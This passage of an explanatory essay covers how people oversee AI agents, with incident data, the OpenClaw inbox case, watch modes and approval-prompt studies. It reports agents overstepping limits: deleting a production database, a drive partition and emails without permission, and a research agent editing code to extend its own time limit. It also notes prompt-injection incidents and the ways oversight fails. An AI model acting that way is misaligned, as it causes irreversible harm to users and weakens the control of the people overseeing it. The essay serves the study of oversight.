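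The median turn lasts 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study, so users hardly have time to start other work. But turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, and few people could watch anything closely for that long.

Neglect time is how long a user can safely ignore an agent, while the length of a turn is only how long the agent worked before it stopped. An agent that runs for 45 minutes can make its worst mistake in the first minute, so using these turn lengths as neglect times in the fan-out formula can overstate how many agents one user can oversee. If the user needs 30 seconds to check a finished turn, the formula would give two agents for 45-second turns and 91 for 45-minute turns.

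## How quickly an agent's mistake becomes permanent

In the worst case, the translator looks away just as the first sign of a mistake appears, so the whole lapse comes out of the time she has to stop the agent:

longest safe lapse = time to irreversible effect − time to notice, understand and decide − stopping delay

The time to irreversible effect runs from the first visible sign of a mistake to the moment when nobody can undo the harm with an acceptable amount of money or effort. The overseer can look away for that time minus two delays. The first runs from when she looks back until she gives the stop command. The second, the stopping delay, runs from that command until the agent stops. If the two delays add up to more than the time to irreversible effect, she will be too late even if she never looks away.

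The condition for the driver behind a braking car had the same form, with the gap between the cars setting the time available.

### A deletion and a draft

Suppose the agent displays a command to permanently delete a folder of contracts, then runs it two seconds later. The translator needs about three seconds to read the folder's name, realise it is the wrong one and press Stop, and the agent takes another second to halt. Three seconds is not slow. Drivers given five seconds' warning in Gold's study took 2.1 seconds on average just to start braking, even though an alarm had told them to act.

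Now suppose the agent drafts the email to the wrong Anna, leaves it open for five minutes while it looks for the revised quote, and then sends it. The translator needs 20 seconds to find the draft and check it. The agent takes five seconds to stop because it is in the middle of a search.

| | Deletion | Email sent 4 s after the address appears | Email drafted 5 min before sending |
|---|---|---|---|
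| Time to irreversible effect | 2 s | 4 s | 300 s |
| Notice, understand and decide | 3 s | 3 s | 20 s |
| Stopping delay | 1 s | 1 s | 5 s |
| Longest safe lapse | −2 s | 0 s | 275 s |

These reaction times and stopping delays are invented, but other plausible figures would give much the same results for the deletion and the draft. Even if the stop button worked instantly, she would be a second too late to stop the deletion. She could spend a minute checking the draft and still have nearly four minutes to spare.

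In the middle column, the outcome depends on how quickly the translator can spot the mistake. If she is already looking at the address line and half expects an error, she might react in one second and have two left over. If the address looks plausible and she has to check it against an old email, she can't react in time.

She has the full five minutes only if the wrong address is in the draft from the start. If the agent fills it in just before sending, she has four seconds, however long the draft was open. She also has to look at the draft itself, since she learns nothing about the address if she sees the agent searching for the quote in another window. If both conditions are met, a look every 2 minutes and 14 seconds, the best interval in the earlier example, would comfortably catch the mistake before the email is sent.

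Whether an action is irreversible depends on the software as well as the action. If the software moved the same folder to a trash folder that keeps files for 30 days, the translator would have 30 days instead of two seconds to reverse the mistake, though she would still have to notice that the folder was missing.

### Where agents differ from cars

Some of the driving research should also apply to overseeing AI agents, because it is more about people than cars. Overseers can also be surprised by a sudden change during a short lapse in attention, and they need time to reorient after they look back.

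The number of seconds doesn't carry over from cars to agents, because a car moves continuously and an agent acts in separate steps. Between steps, the translator's files and accounts mostly stay as they are.

An agent is also easier to stop safely than a car. A driver who brakes hard on a motorway at every suspicion will eventually cause a crash, but if the translator pauses her agent because an address looks odd, the email stays in the drafts folder and she loses a few seconds. It therefore makes sense for her to stop the agent even when she is only slightly worried. Stopping is sometimes riskier, such as when an agent has cancelled one flight and not yet booked the replacement.

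The overseer's job is also harder than the driver's because the agent's mistakes are less visible. A driver can see the brake lights of the car ahead and the gap closing, but when the agent deletes the accountant's letter, the screen looks much as it did when the agent deleted the newsletters. The overseer may see no clear sign of the mistake until after the harm is done.

An agent's pace is also less regular than a car's. A car's speed changes little from one second to the next, so a driver can judge from the last look roughly how far the car will travel during the next glance away. An agent can file receipts for an hour without doing anything permanent and then send ten emails in a few seconds, so its average rate of irreversible actions would be a poor estimate for either period.

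### How fast agents act

Agents that operate ordinary screens are often slower than people expect. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) timed them on 100 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test in which an agent works in real desktop applications. With one model, a task took 666 seconds on average, of which 197 were spent carrying out actions and waiting for the screen, and the rest on the model's reasoning. Their figures imply about 29 steps per task and 23 seconds per step, including about 16 seconds of reasoning.

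An overseer may not be able to use those 23 seconds. The agent acts at the end of its reasoning, so if the product shows the action only as it happens, the time between the first sign of the action and its effect can be close to zero. A product that displayed the intended action before the click would give the user longer. OSWorld's official scripts pause for up to ten seconds, but the pause comes after the action, so it lets a page load without giving anyone a chance to object beforehand.

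Agents that run commands can do far more in one step than agents that click. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine job in a test environment for the company PocketOS when it deleted the company's production database and every volume-level backup in about nine seconds. It used an access key issued for managing web domains, but the key also allowed it to delete live data. Stopping the agent after four seconds might have saved some of the data or none, depending on what it deleted first.

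### What public incident records count

The PocketOS case comes from a collection of failures in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. They searched for agent products, tags and words in titles, removed duplicates, and checked the remaining 950 against the original news reports. They kept 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026 in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it.

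Their definition of an agent is broad. The 695 incidents involve chatbots that invented newspaper articles, a smart speaker that played loud music at two in the morning, and software that deleted files. The team coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person took part in each action, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system made decisions and acted on them itself. It then sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several.

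In sixty incidents, the failure was visible but there was no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. Fifty-four of these occurred at high autonomy. Some, like the PocketOS deletion, happened too fast for anyone to react. In others, no one had built in a point where a person could step in. For example, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone tricked it with a request worded as routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had gone.

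Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what journalists and others reported, so 60 in 695, or about 9%, is not the share of all agent failures that happen too fast to stop. Dramatic failures, such as a database deleted in nine seconds, attract coverage, while mistakes that someone caught in time rarely reach the news. The search also missed some relevant incidents. Of 280 unselected records the team checked, 23 belonged in the collection.

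A more basic obstacle to using the inequality is that neither database records how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, or whether anyone could undo the result. Until they do, researchers can collect examples of agents quickly causing irreversible effects, but they can't say how common these cases are.

The time available to undo a mistake depends heavily on details that a user might never think about. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's stored files, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waitlist and then reported that it couldn't give the person their place back. An overseer who assumes that deleted files and cancelled bookings can be restored may be wrong about both.

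In 152 incidents, people did not notice an error before it affected later actions or other people. In one, a coding agent wrote a login check that let in the users it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications were released with the flaw. The time to irreversible effect may have been days, but nobody noticed the flaw, so how long the overseer looked away hardly mattered. The inequality assumes that a person who looks back will recognise the mistake, but many of the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to do so.

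An overseer can also watch the agent and see no sign of a mistake. A user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

### Waiting for the agent to correct itself

An overseer who notices an error doesn't always need to act, because agents correct some errors themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 recordings of agents at work. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks.

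One agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later to carry on.

Half of the recoveries took no more than two steps on the desktop or three on the web, counted from the start of the error, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. At the pace that Su and colleagues measured, two steps would take about 45 seconds, although the two studies used different models. Newer models may recover more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors on the desktop, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

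The translator who watched the agent fill in an unfamiliar address waited because it had corrected its own slips twice that morning. She had some reason to expect another correction. When an agent had already recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Even at 76%, waiting is a poor choice here, because the agent needs steps to recover and its next step may be to press Send. If she pauses it unnecessarily, she loses a few seconds. If the address is wrong and she waits, about one time in four the error would stay and the quote would go to the wrong client.

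If the agent has put a receipt in the wrong folder, the overseer should probably wait, since she can move it later and the agent may well do it for her.

The study's definition of recovery also works better for receipts than for emails. The study counted an error as resolved once the agent had removed it or got around the obstacle it posed for the task. By that standard, an agent that emailed the wrong Anna and then the right one might count as having recovered, because the right client now knows about the new time, even though the wrong client still has the quote.

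Duan and colleagues did not intervene in any of the tasks, so their results can't show when intervention helped. Agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks, against 20.6% for those that recovered from none, but easier tasks may explain part of the difference. The team also built a system to predict whether an agent would recover from a given error. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that persisted, depending on the model, but it was told where each error occurred, which an absent overseer can't find out.

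### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was watching her AI agent but couldn't stop it. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini and took instructions by chat message. She had asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

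Her real inbox was much larger. An AI model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the agent compacts it by replacing earlier parts with a summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture in a format that discards detail. The summary left out Yue's instruction to wait for permission. Because that instruction existed only in the conversation, nothing else stopped the agent from acting without her approval.

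The agent began running commands to throw away old mail. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat, in which she sent four messages while the commands kept coming. At around that time, OpenClaw's code halted a run only if the user sent exactly "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt" (OpenClaw, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*), and none of her messages matched.

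| Time | Yue's message | On the stop list then | On the later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

"I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there.

Her first message was a question, so she seems to have spent up to a minute or two working out what was happening. She then spent more than a minute ordering the agent to stop, and it was still running when she set off for the computer. If the agent needed only a few seconds to throw away a message after deciding to, watching more closely would not have saved that message. She could save only the messages it hadn't reached yet, so running to the computer was still worthwhile.

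Tom's Hardware reported that readers later told Yue a plain "stop" would have worked. That may be true, but few people in a hurry would guess that adding the product's name made the command useless. OpenClaw's release notes (2026) show that version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to its list of stop phrases. Her remaining order, "stop don't do anything", appears in the longer list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. The same page gives a separate instruction for ending commands the agent has started in the background, so a stop phrase may not be enough for those.

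A message that isn't on the list still reaches the agent, but later. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes the default in a version from mid-2026, which may differ from February's. The software holds an ordinary message until the agent has finished the commands it is running, then passes it to the model before the model's next turn. If one command loops through an entire inbox, a message such as "please leave my emails alone" could arrive after the last email is gone. Users can change a setting so that any new message interrupts the run, but then the agent also stops whenever they add a helpful detail.

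Accounts differ on how much email Yue lost. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where people can usually recover them for a while. One command targeted everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. By March, speakers at Mobile World Congress were describing the loss as her "entire inbox", as quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

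There have been other cases like hers. Wang and colleagues count 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop a system or hand control to a person failed. In 17 of them, the system was operating with high autonomy. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot kept sending technicians out on unnecessary visits while staff were trying to stop it.

Yue called the episode a rookie mistake and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success. She had expected the wrong thing of the agent, much as the drivers had trusted a car that had never encountered a garbage bag. Once the deletions began, though, she was paying enough attention.

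### What agents miss between screenshots

Most agents that operate screens see nothing that happens between one screenshot and the next, so they don't watch the screen continuously while the user is away. In desktop tests by Su and colleagues, the model spent about 70% of each task reasoning from a screenshot that might already be out of date.

The screen can change between an agent's screenshot and its action because a page finishes loading, a notification appears or a list reorders itself. About 17% of the unmodified agents' actions were stale, meaning they were valid for the screenshot but invalidated by a later change to the screen. In a colour-matching game, for example, an agent chose the cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The click would have landed on orange if a monitoring program had not cancelled it.

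Something similar could happen in the translator's inbox. The agent sees a newsletter in the third row and prepares to delete it. A new message arrives, every row moves down by one, and the agent's click on the third row deletes the accountant's letter. Even if the translator had read the agent's plan, she would have found nothing wrong with it, because the plan was to delete a newsletter. Her only warning would be the list moving, perhaps less than a second before the click.

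NightWatch, the study's monitoring program, uses a small model to check the screen continuously while the main model reasons. It interrupts the reasoning when something important changes, cancels clicks whose targets have moved, and tells the agent when a page is ready. It cut stale actions, which are based on an outdated view of the screen, from 17.4% to 8.3% with the first model and from 17.2% to 11.8% with the second, smaller model.

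NightWatch checks for changes that make an action invalid, such as a missing button or a new dialog box. It was not built to identify which Anna the translator meant, and a wrong address that stays unchanged on the screen would not trigger it. With the first model, it also shortened the average task by 8%, mostly by cutting the waits between steps, so a person has slightly less time to look up before the next action.

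## Pausing the agent when nobody is watching

A product can stop the agent when its users look away, even though it can't make them look back in time. If the translator's agent paused whenever she looked away, five seconds on her phone would delay the email to Anna by five seconds. When she looked back, the email would still be on the screen, unsent, with the wrong address. This only works if the software can tell that she has looked away, a problem railways have been working on for more than a century.

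### Pedals, buttons and bridge alarms

The oldest solution is the dead man's pedal or handle, which a train driver has to hold down while the train moves. The brakes come on if the driver lets go, but a driver can collapse without letting go. In January 2003, a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal down. The train entered a 60 km/h curve at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing him and six passengers.

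A vigilance device requires a train driver to keep repeating an action. In Germany, drivers have to release a pedal briefly at least every 30 seconds. EU rules let railways choose an interval between 5 and 60 seconds and count holding the pedal down for too long as a sign that the driver is inactive.

US rules for newer locomotives tie the interval to speed:

seconds between responses = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

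That gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in both cases, so the rule in effect limits distance. A similar rule for an AI agent would count actions. It might stop the agent after ten actions without a response from the user, however long those actions took.

Ships need a different last step, because a ship that cuts its engine keeps moving and may drift into danger. A 2002 standard from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, requires the officer on watch to press a reset button at set intervals. The button has to be somewhere on the bridge with a proper view out. If the officer doesn't press it, the last step is an alarm that summons other people.

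| System | Time allowed | If there is no response |
|---|---|---|
| German trains | 30 s | A light comes on, a buzzer follows after 2.5 s, and the train brakes 2.5 s later |
| Ships | 3 to 12 min, set on board | A light comes on, an alarm sounds on the bridge after 15 s, another reaches a backup officer or the captain 15 s later, and a third reaches more of the crew after a further 90 s or more |

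At the longest setting, an officer could fall asleep just after pressing the button, and nobody else would know for twelve and a half minutes. At 15 knots, the ship would travel about three nautical miles in that time. The setting may suit the open ocean, but it is far too long for a narrow channel.

Most of the evidence about these devices comes from accident investigations. This is a serious limitation because collisions that an alarm prevented are rarely reported. Some investigations found that the crew hadn't used the alarm. When the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground in Scotland in 2015, the officer on watch had been drinking and the bridge alarm was off.

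A person can keep a safety device from triggering without being alert. In November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, took a sharp bend at more than three times the speed limit and overturned, killing seven people. Investigators concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness, perhaps because he briefly fell asleep. He had kept hold of the controller, which was all the tram's safety device required. The tram operator later installed cameras that track drivers' eyes.

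### Five seconds in a car

Cars have also moved from sensing hands on the wheel to tracking eyes. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers cars with partial automation. When the driver looks away from the road, the car must ask them to look back after no more than five seconds. Europe's distraction warnings allow only 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings escalate and the car eventually stops itself. Drivers who repeatedly let it get that far can lose the use of the system for the rest of the trip.

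Drivers respond to such reminders, though perhaps not as designers hope. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, reported on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Most of these ended within about three seconds, and the drivers learned to keep the system running by stopping the warnings from escalating. But as the weeks passed, they also looked away and did other things more around the warnings.

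About half of the warnings went to people who had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. A camera would avoid many of those false alarms, but it wouldn't have helped the test-track drivers who hit the garbage bag while looking straight at it.

### Watch mode in 2025

OpenAI brought the idea to software agents in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used websites through its own browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how, on sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email services, the product paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. An example warning for Gmail explained that the site handled sensitive information and gave the user buttons to keep the task paused or to monitor it. The user could resume the task by coming back, without approving any particular action.

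Email was a sensible place to start, because the model sent one email to the wrong recipient when OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 typical tasks.

Watch mode would have helped the translator if she had opened another page. It would have helped less if she had left Operator on the screen and picked up her phone, because the agent would have continued until the software judged her inactive. OpenAI's description doesn't give the time limit for this. With a limit of 30 seconds, which would be strict by the standards of office software, the agent would have sent the email 26 seconds before the pause.

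OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes a broader watch mode for Operator's successor. It came on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. Keeping it on closes a gap, since an agent that has read a client's quote in an inbox can paste it into a form on another site ten minutes later. OpenAI presented the rule as protection against the agent's own mistakes, harmful requests from users, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email.

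In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, on "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions" the agent would pause to make sure the user was watching. Dane Stuckey, the company's security chief, added that users had to keep the tab active. Willison (2025) quotes his explanation in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* and describes trying the feature, called watch mode, on the programming site GitHub and on an online bank. Neither site seemed to trigger it, and the agent kept working after Willison switched to another application.

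One person's test of two sites doesn't show that the feature was broken. GitHub may not have been on OpenAI's list, and a tab can remain the active one in its window while the user works in another program. But the second possibility is itself a problem, because a user could meet the rule by leaving the bank's tab active while answering messages in another program.

### What is left of it

OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and that its agent features would move into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now says that the agent is no longer available and directs people to ChatGPT Work, though older text further down the page still lists watch mode among the safeguards.

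OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the replacement can continue a task after the user leaves the conversation, closes the computer or turns off the phone, including on sites where the user has signed in. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation of a consequential action. In 2025, the agent would have stopped sorting the translator's inbox when she left, but now it can continue without her and is supposed to stop before a step that is hard to reverse.

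The desktop app has its own browser, in which the user and the agent can see the same page. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the agent asks before it uses a new website, unless the user has chosen a more permissive setting. The document doesn't mention any requirement that the user watch the agent.

Codex can also operate other programs on a Mac. OpenAI's *Computer Use* advises users to "stay present" during tasks involving things like payments, passwords or security settings, but the documentation describes no pause to enforce this. An optional setting lets Codex keep working after the Mac has locked. If someone then touches the keyboard or mouse, the Mac locks again, and Codex can't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand. This protects the machine from passers-by but doesn't respond to the user leaving.

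OpenAI may still use watch mode in places it doesn't describe, but using it as a general rule would defeat the purpose of a browser that works while its user is asleep. The company now relies mainly on the agent to identify when a person is needed.

### Present, busy and wrong

Even if a product paused reliably whenever its user left, the user could still miss problems while present. The best evidence on how much users catch comes from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 programmers were present throughout and still left most of the silent defects in place.

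Each participant did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, two of each kind:

- The agent wrote correct code.
- The agent wrote code with a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks.
- The agent wrote code that visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants readily spotted visible failures, which they could hardly ignore because the checks had to pass before they could hand in the work. The instructions also warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task with a silent defect, the code added up customers' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal the defect, but participants could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, since the total should be zero.

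The team traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from it | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. Only six tasks had no extra check. The largest loss came at the next step, where people reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, the person misread evidence that was on the screen. Pausing the agent when the user is absent wouldn't have interrupted any of this.

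Confidence barely distinguished good oversight from bad. In the first round of tasks, people who had fixed the defect averaged 4.30 on a five-point confidence scale, and people who had missed it averaged 4.12. After seeing how they had done, people were about as confident on average in the second round, but their success rate rose from 10 of 36 tasks to 18 of 35, mostly because they chose better checks and read the results of those checks more accurately. Asking people how thorough they had been was more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

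The eye-tracking results were contradictory. Across all participants, those who fixed the defect rested their eyes on fewer spots per minute than those who didn't (147 against 167), which might suggest calmer reading. But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed one looked at about seven more spots per minute when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch didn't separate success from failure either.

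People who fixed the defect also spent less of their time typing. A watch mode that treats a lack of typing as inactivity could therefore pause the agent for its most careful overseers and let it run for someone who keeps clicking.

Several of the results come from very few people. After a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 if a correct task came in between. This could mean that one success is enough to make people less watchful again, but the 1 of 11 figure comes from six participants. The comparison by skill includes only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Detection also varied greatly by defect, as 9 of 12 people caught the missing refunds and 1 of 12 caught a fault in a class timetable.

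### Following the agent's eyes

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied oversight that was closer to live watching. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data or a form that wrongly implied the user had to register. Twenty-two people did half the tasks themselves. For the other half, they oversaw the agent Operator by watching a recorded video of it, which they could pause, skip or let continue.

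The paper's text reports that people fell for fewer tricks as overseers on 14 of the 16 sites, but its table shows an improvement on ten, no difference on four and a worse result on two. With about 11 people in each comparison, small differences mean little, but some differences were large. For example, 80% of overseers avoided the ticked box, compared with 33% of people working alone.

Oversight does not explain all of that. In an earlier test without people, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The overseers did well on the sites where the agent had already made a safe choice, but much worse on the five where it had asked, which were their five lowest scores. Only a quarter avoided the unnecessary registration, and a third found the hidden information.

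Overseers also noticed less, reporting nothing manipulative 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked and ignored the rest of the page, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The translator could show the same tunnelling by watching the agent type a friendly message to Anna and never looking at the other Anna in the address book.

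In their Data & Society report on oversight, Passi and Singh treat real-time monitoring as one of three practices, alongside steering an agent beforehand and auditing it afterwards. Monitoring is meant to catch serious failures while the work is still under way. They argue that people can intervene in time only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause gives them a little control but doesn't help them understand the system or see what it is doing. When the translator returns to a paused agent, she still has to find out what it did before it stopped.

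The computational biologists in the study, who test agents for a living, don't watch them continuously. They run the agents under fixed conditions and examine the records afterwards. This is reasonable when they can discard a bad result, and it suggests that even experts see little value in watching a run throughout.

Passi and Singh also describe an agent that Sakana AI built to carry out research, with a limit on how long its experiments could run. When some of them took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A rule that pauses an agent when its user is away therefore needs to be in software that the agent can't change.

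### Showing people what they missed

A camera that can detect where someone is looking could stop the agent and also mark whatever the person hasn't looked at, such as the address line of an email about to be sent.

The results of such displays are mixed. In 2017 the psychologists Trafton Drew and Lauren Williams ran six experiments in which people searched images for a target while the computer showed them which areas they had already covered. The researchers expected people to miss fewer targets or finish sooner, but neither happened in any of the experiments. A 2015 system called EyeFrame drew coloured frames around parts of a display that a person had neglected, and people juggling several tasks performed better with its help. One possible reason for the difference is that the neglected parts kept changing, unlike the still images, so people had something to gain from looking again.

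An older approach marks the places where people have looked longest. In 1990 Harold Kundel and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for small growths, then circled the spots where the radiologists had looked longest. A second look at those spots helped the radiologists find growths they had missed. They had looked straight at some of these growths the first time without recognising them, much like the programmers who misread their own test results.

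Gaze tracking can also help people find their place again. In a 2010 experiment, Dagmar Kern and colleagues highlighted the last spot a person had looked at before turning to another screen. People resumed a visual search considerably faster with the highlight.

None of these studies involved an AI agent. A highlight on an unread address would help the translator if her eyes had skipped it, but it would disappear as soon as she glanced at the line, even if she didn't remember which Anna was which. Showing the address beside the client's last message would let her compare the two, and it wouldn't need a camera.

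### What the law requires

No law or technical standard appears to limit how many seconds or actions a software agent can go unwatched. The closest thing to a general duty is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, override its output and stop it safely with a button or similar control. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

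Article 14 requires neither continuous monitoring nor a specific response time. A company could comply by monitoring the agent live, requiring approval for important steps, or both, as long as the oversight works.

It also doesn't apply yet. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment that the EU institutions agreed in 2026 moves the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that ranks job applicants would fall into the first group, but one that sorts a freelance translator's email would normally fall into neither, so the company that makes it can decide whether the translator has to be there.

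## Asking for approval before each action

When an action triggers an approval prompt, the agent waits for an answer, so the translator can safely look away for as long as she likes. Her absence only delays the action, unless the agent is doing something like buying a train ticket that may sell out.

The danger moves to the moment she answers, when she may click Allow without reading the address. The protection she gets depends on two things:

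share of harmful actions stopped = share that trigger a prompt × share of those prompts the person refuses

### Operator's figures from 2025

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from a batch of emails, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food.

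The released product was supposed to ask for approval before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In a test with 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases that needed a confirmation. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%.

That estimate leaves almost no room for careless answers. If the model asks for approval before about 92% of harmful actions, users have to refuse about 98% of those requests to stop 90% overall. The 92% measures how often the model asked, not how people answered.

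### One dangerous command each

The largest test of how people answer permission prompts comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

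The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the commands to Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check decides in the user's place whether an action can go ahead. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

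If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command, the testers would have stopped only six dangerous commands that auto mode missed. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

If Operator's users had been no more careful than these testers, its confirmations would have stopped about 12.5% of harmful actions (0.92 × 0.136) instead of 90%. The comparison is probably unfair to Operator, because its users read a description of an email or a deletion in ordinary words, while the testers had to interpret a command.

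The 13.6% may well be too low for people working on their own projects. The testers' own files were never at risk, and some may have correctly assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few people are consistently careful or everyone just gets lucky occasionally. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Willison accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's results on attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

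Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch fewer than half as many as auto mode.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, looking at how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work, which would explain some of the difference.

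In the same report, users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The low rejection rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they have thought of something to add. But the contrast shows that Claude Code's users are willing to say no when the question is about what they want done.

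People can also do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. They had good reason to keep reading, because the prompts used plain language, the session took minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, much like Mackworth's volunteers watching for a rare double jump.

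Even the 60% does not measure attention alone. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them may have done so because they liked the idea.

### Why people stop reading

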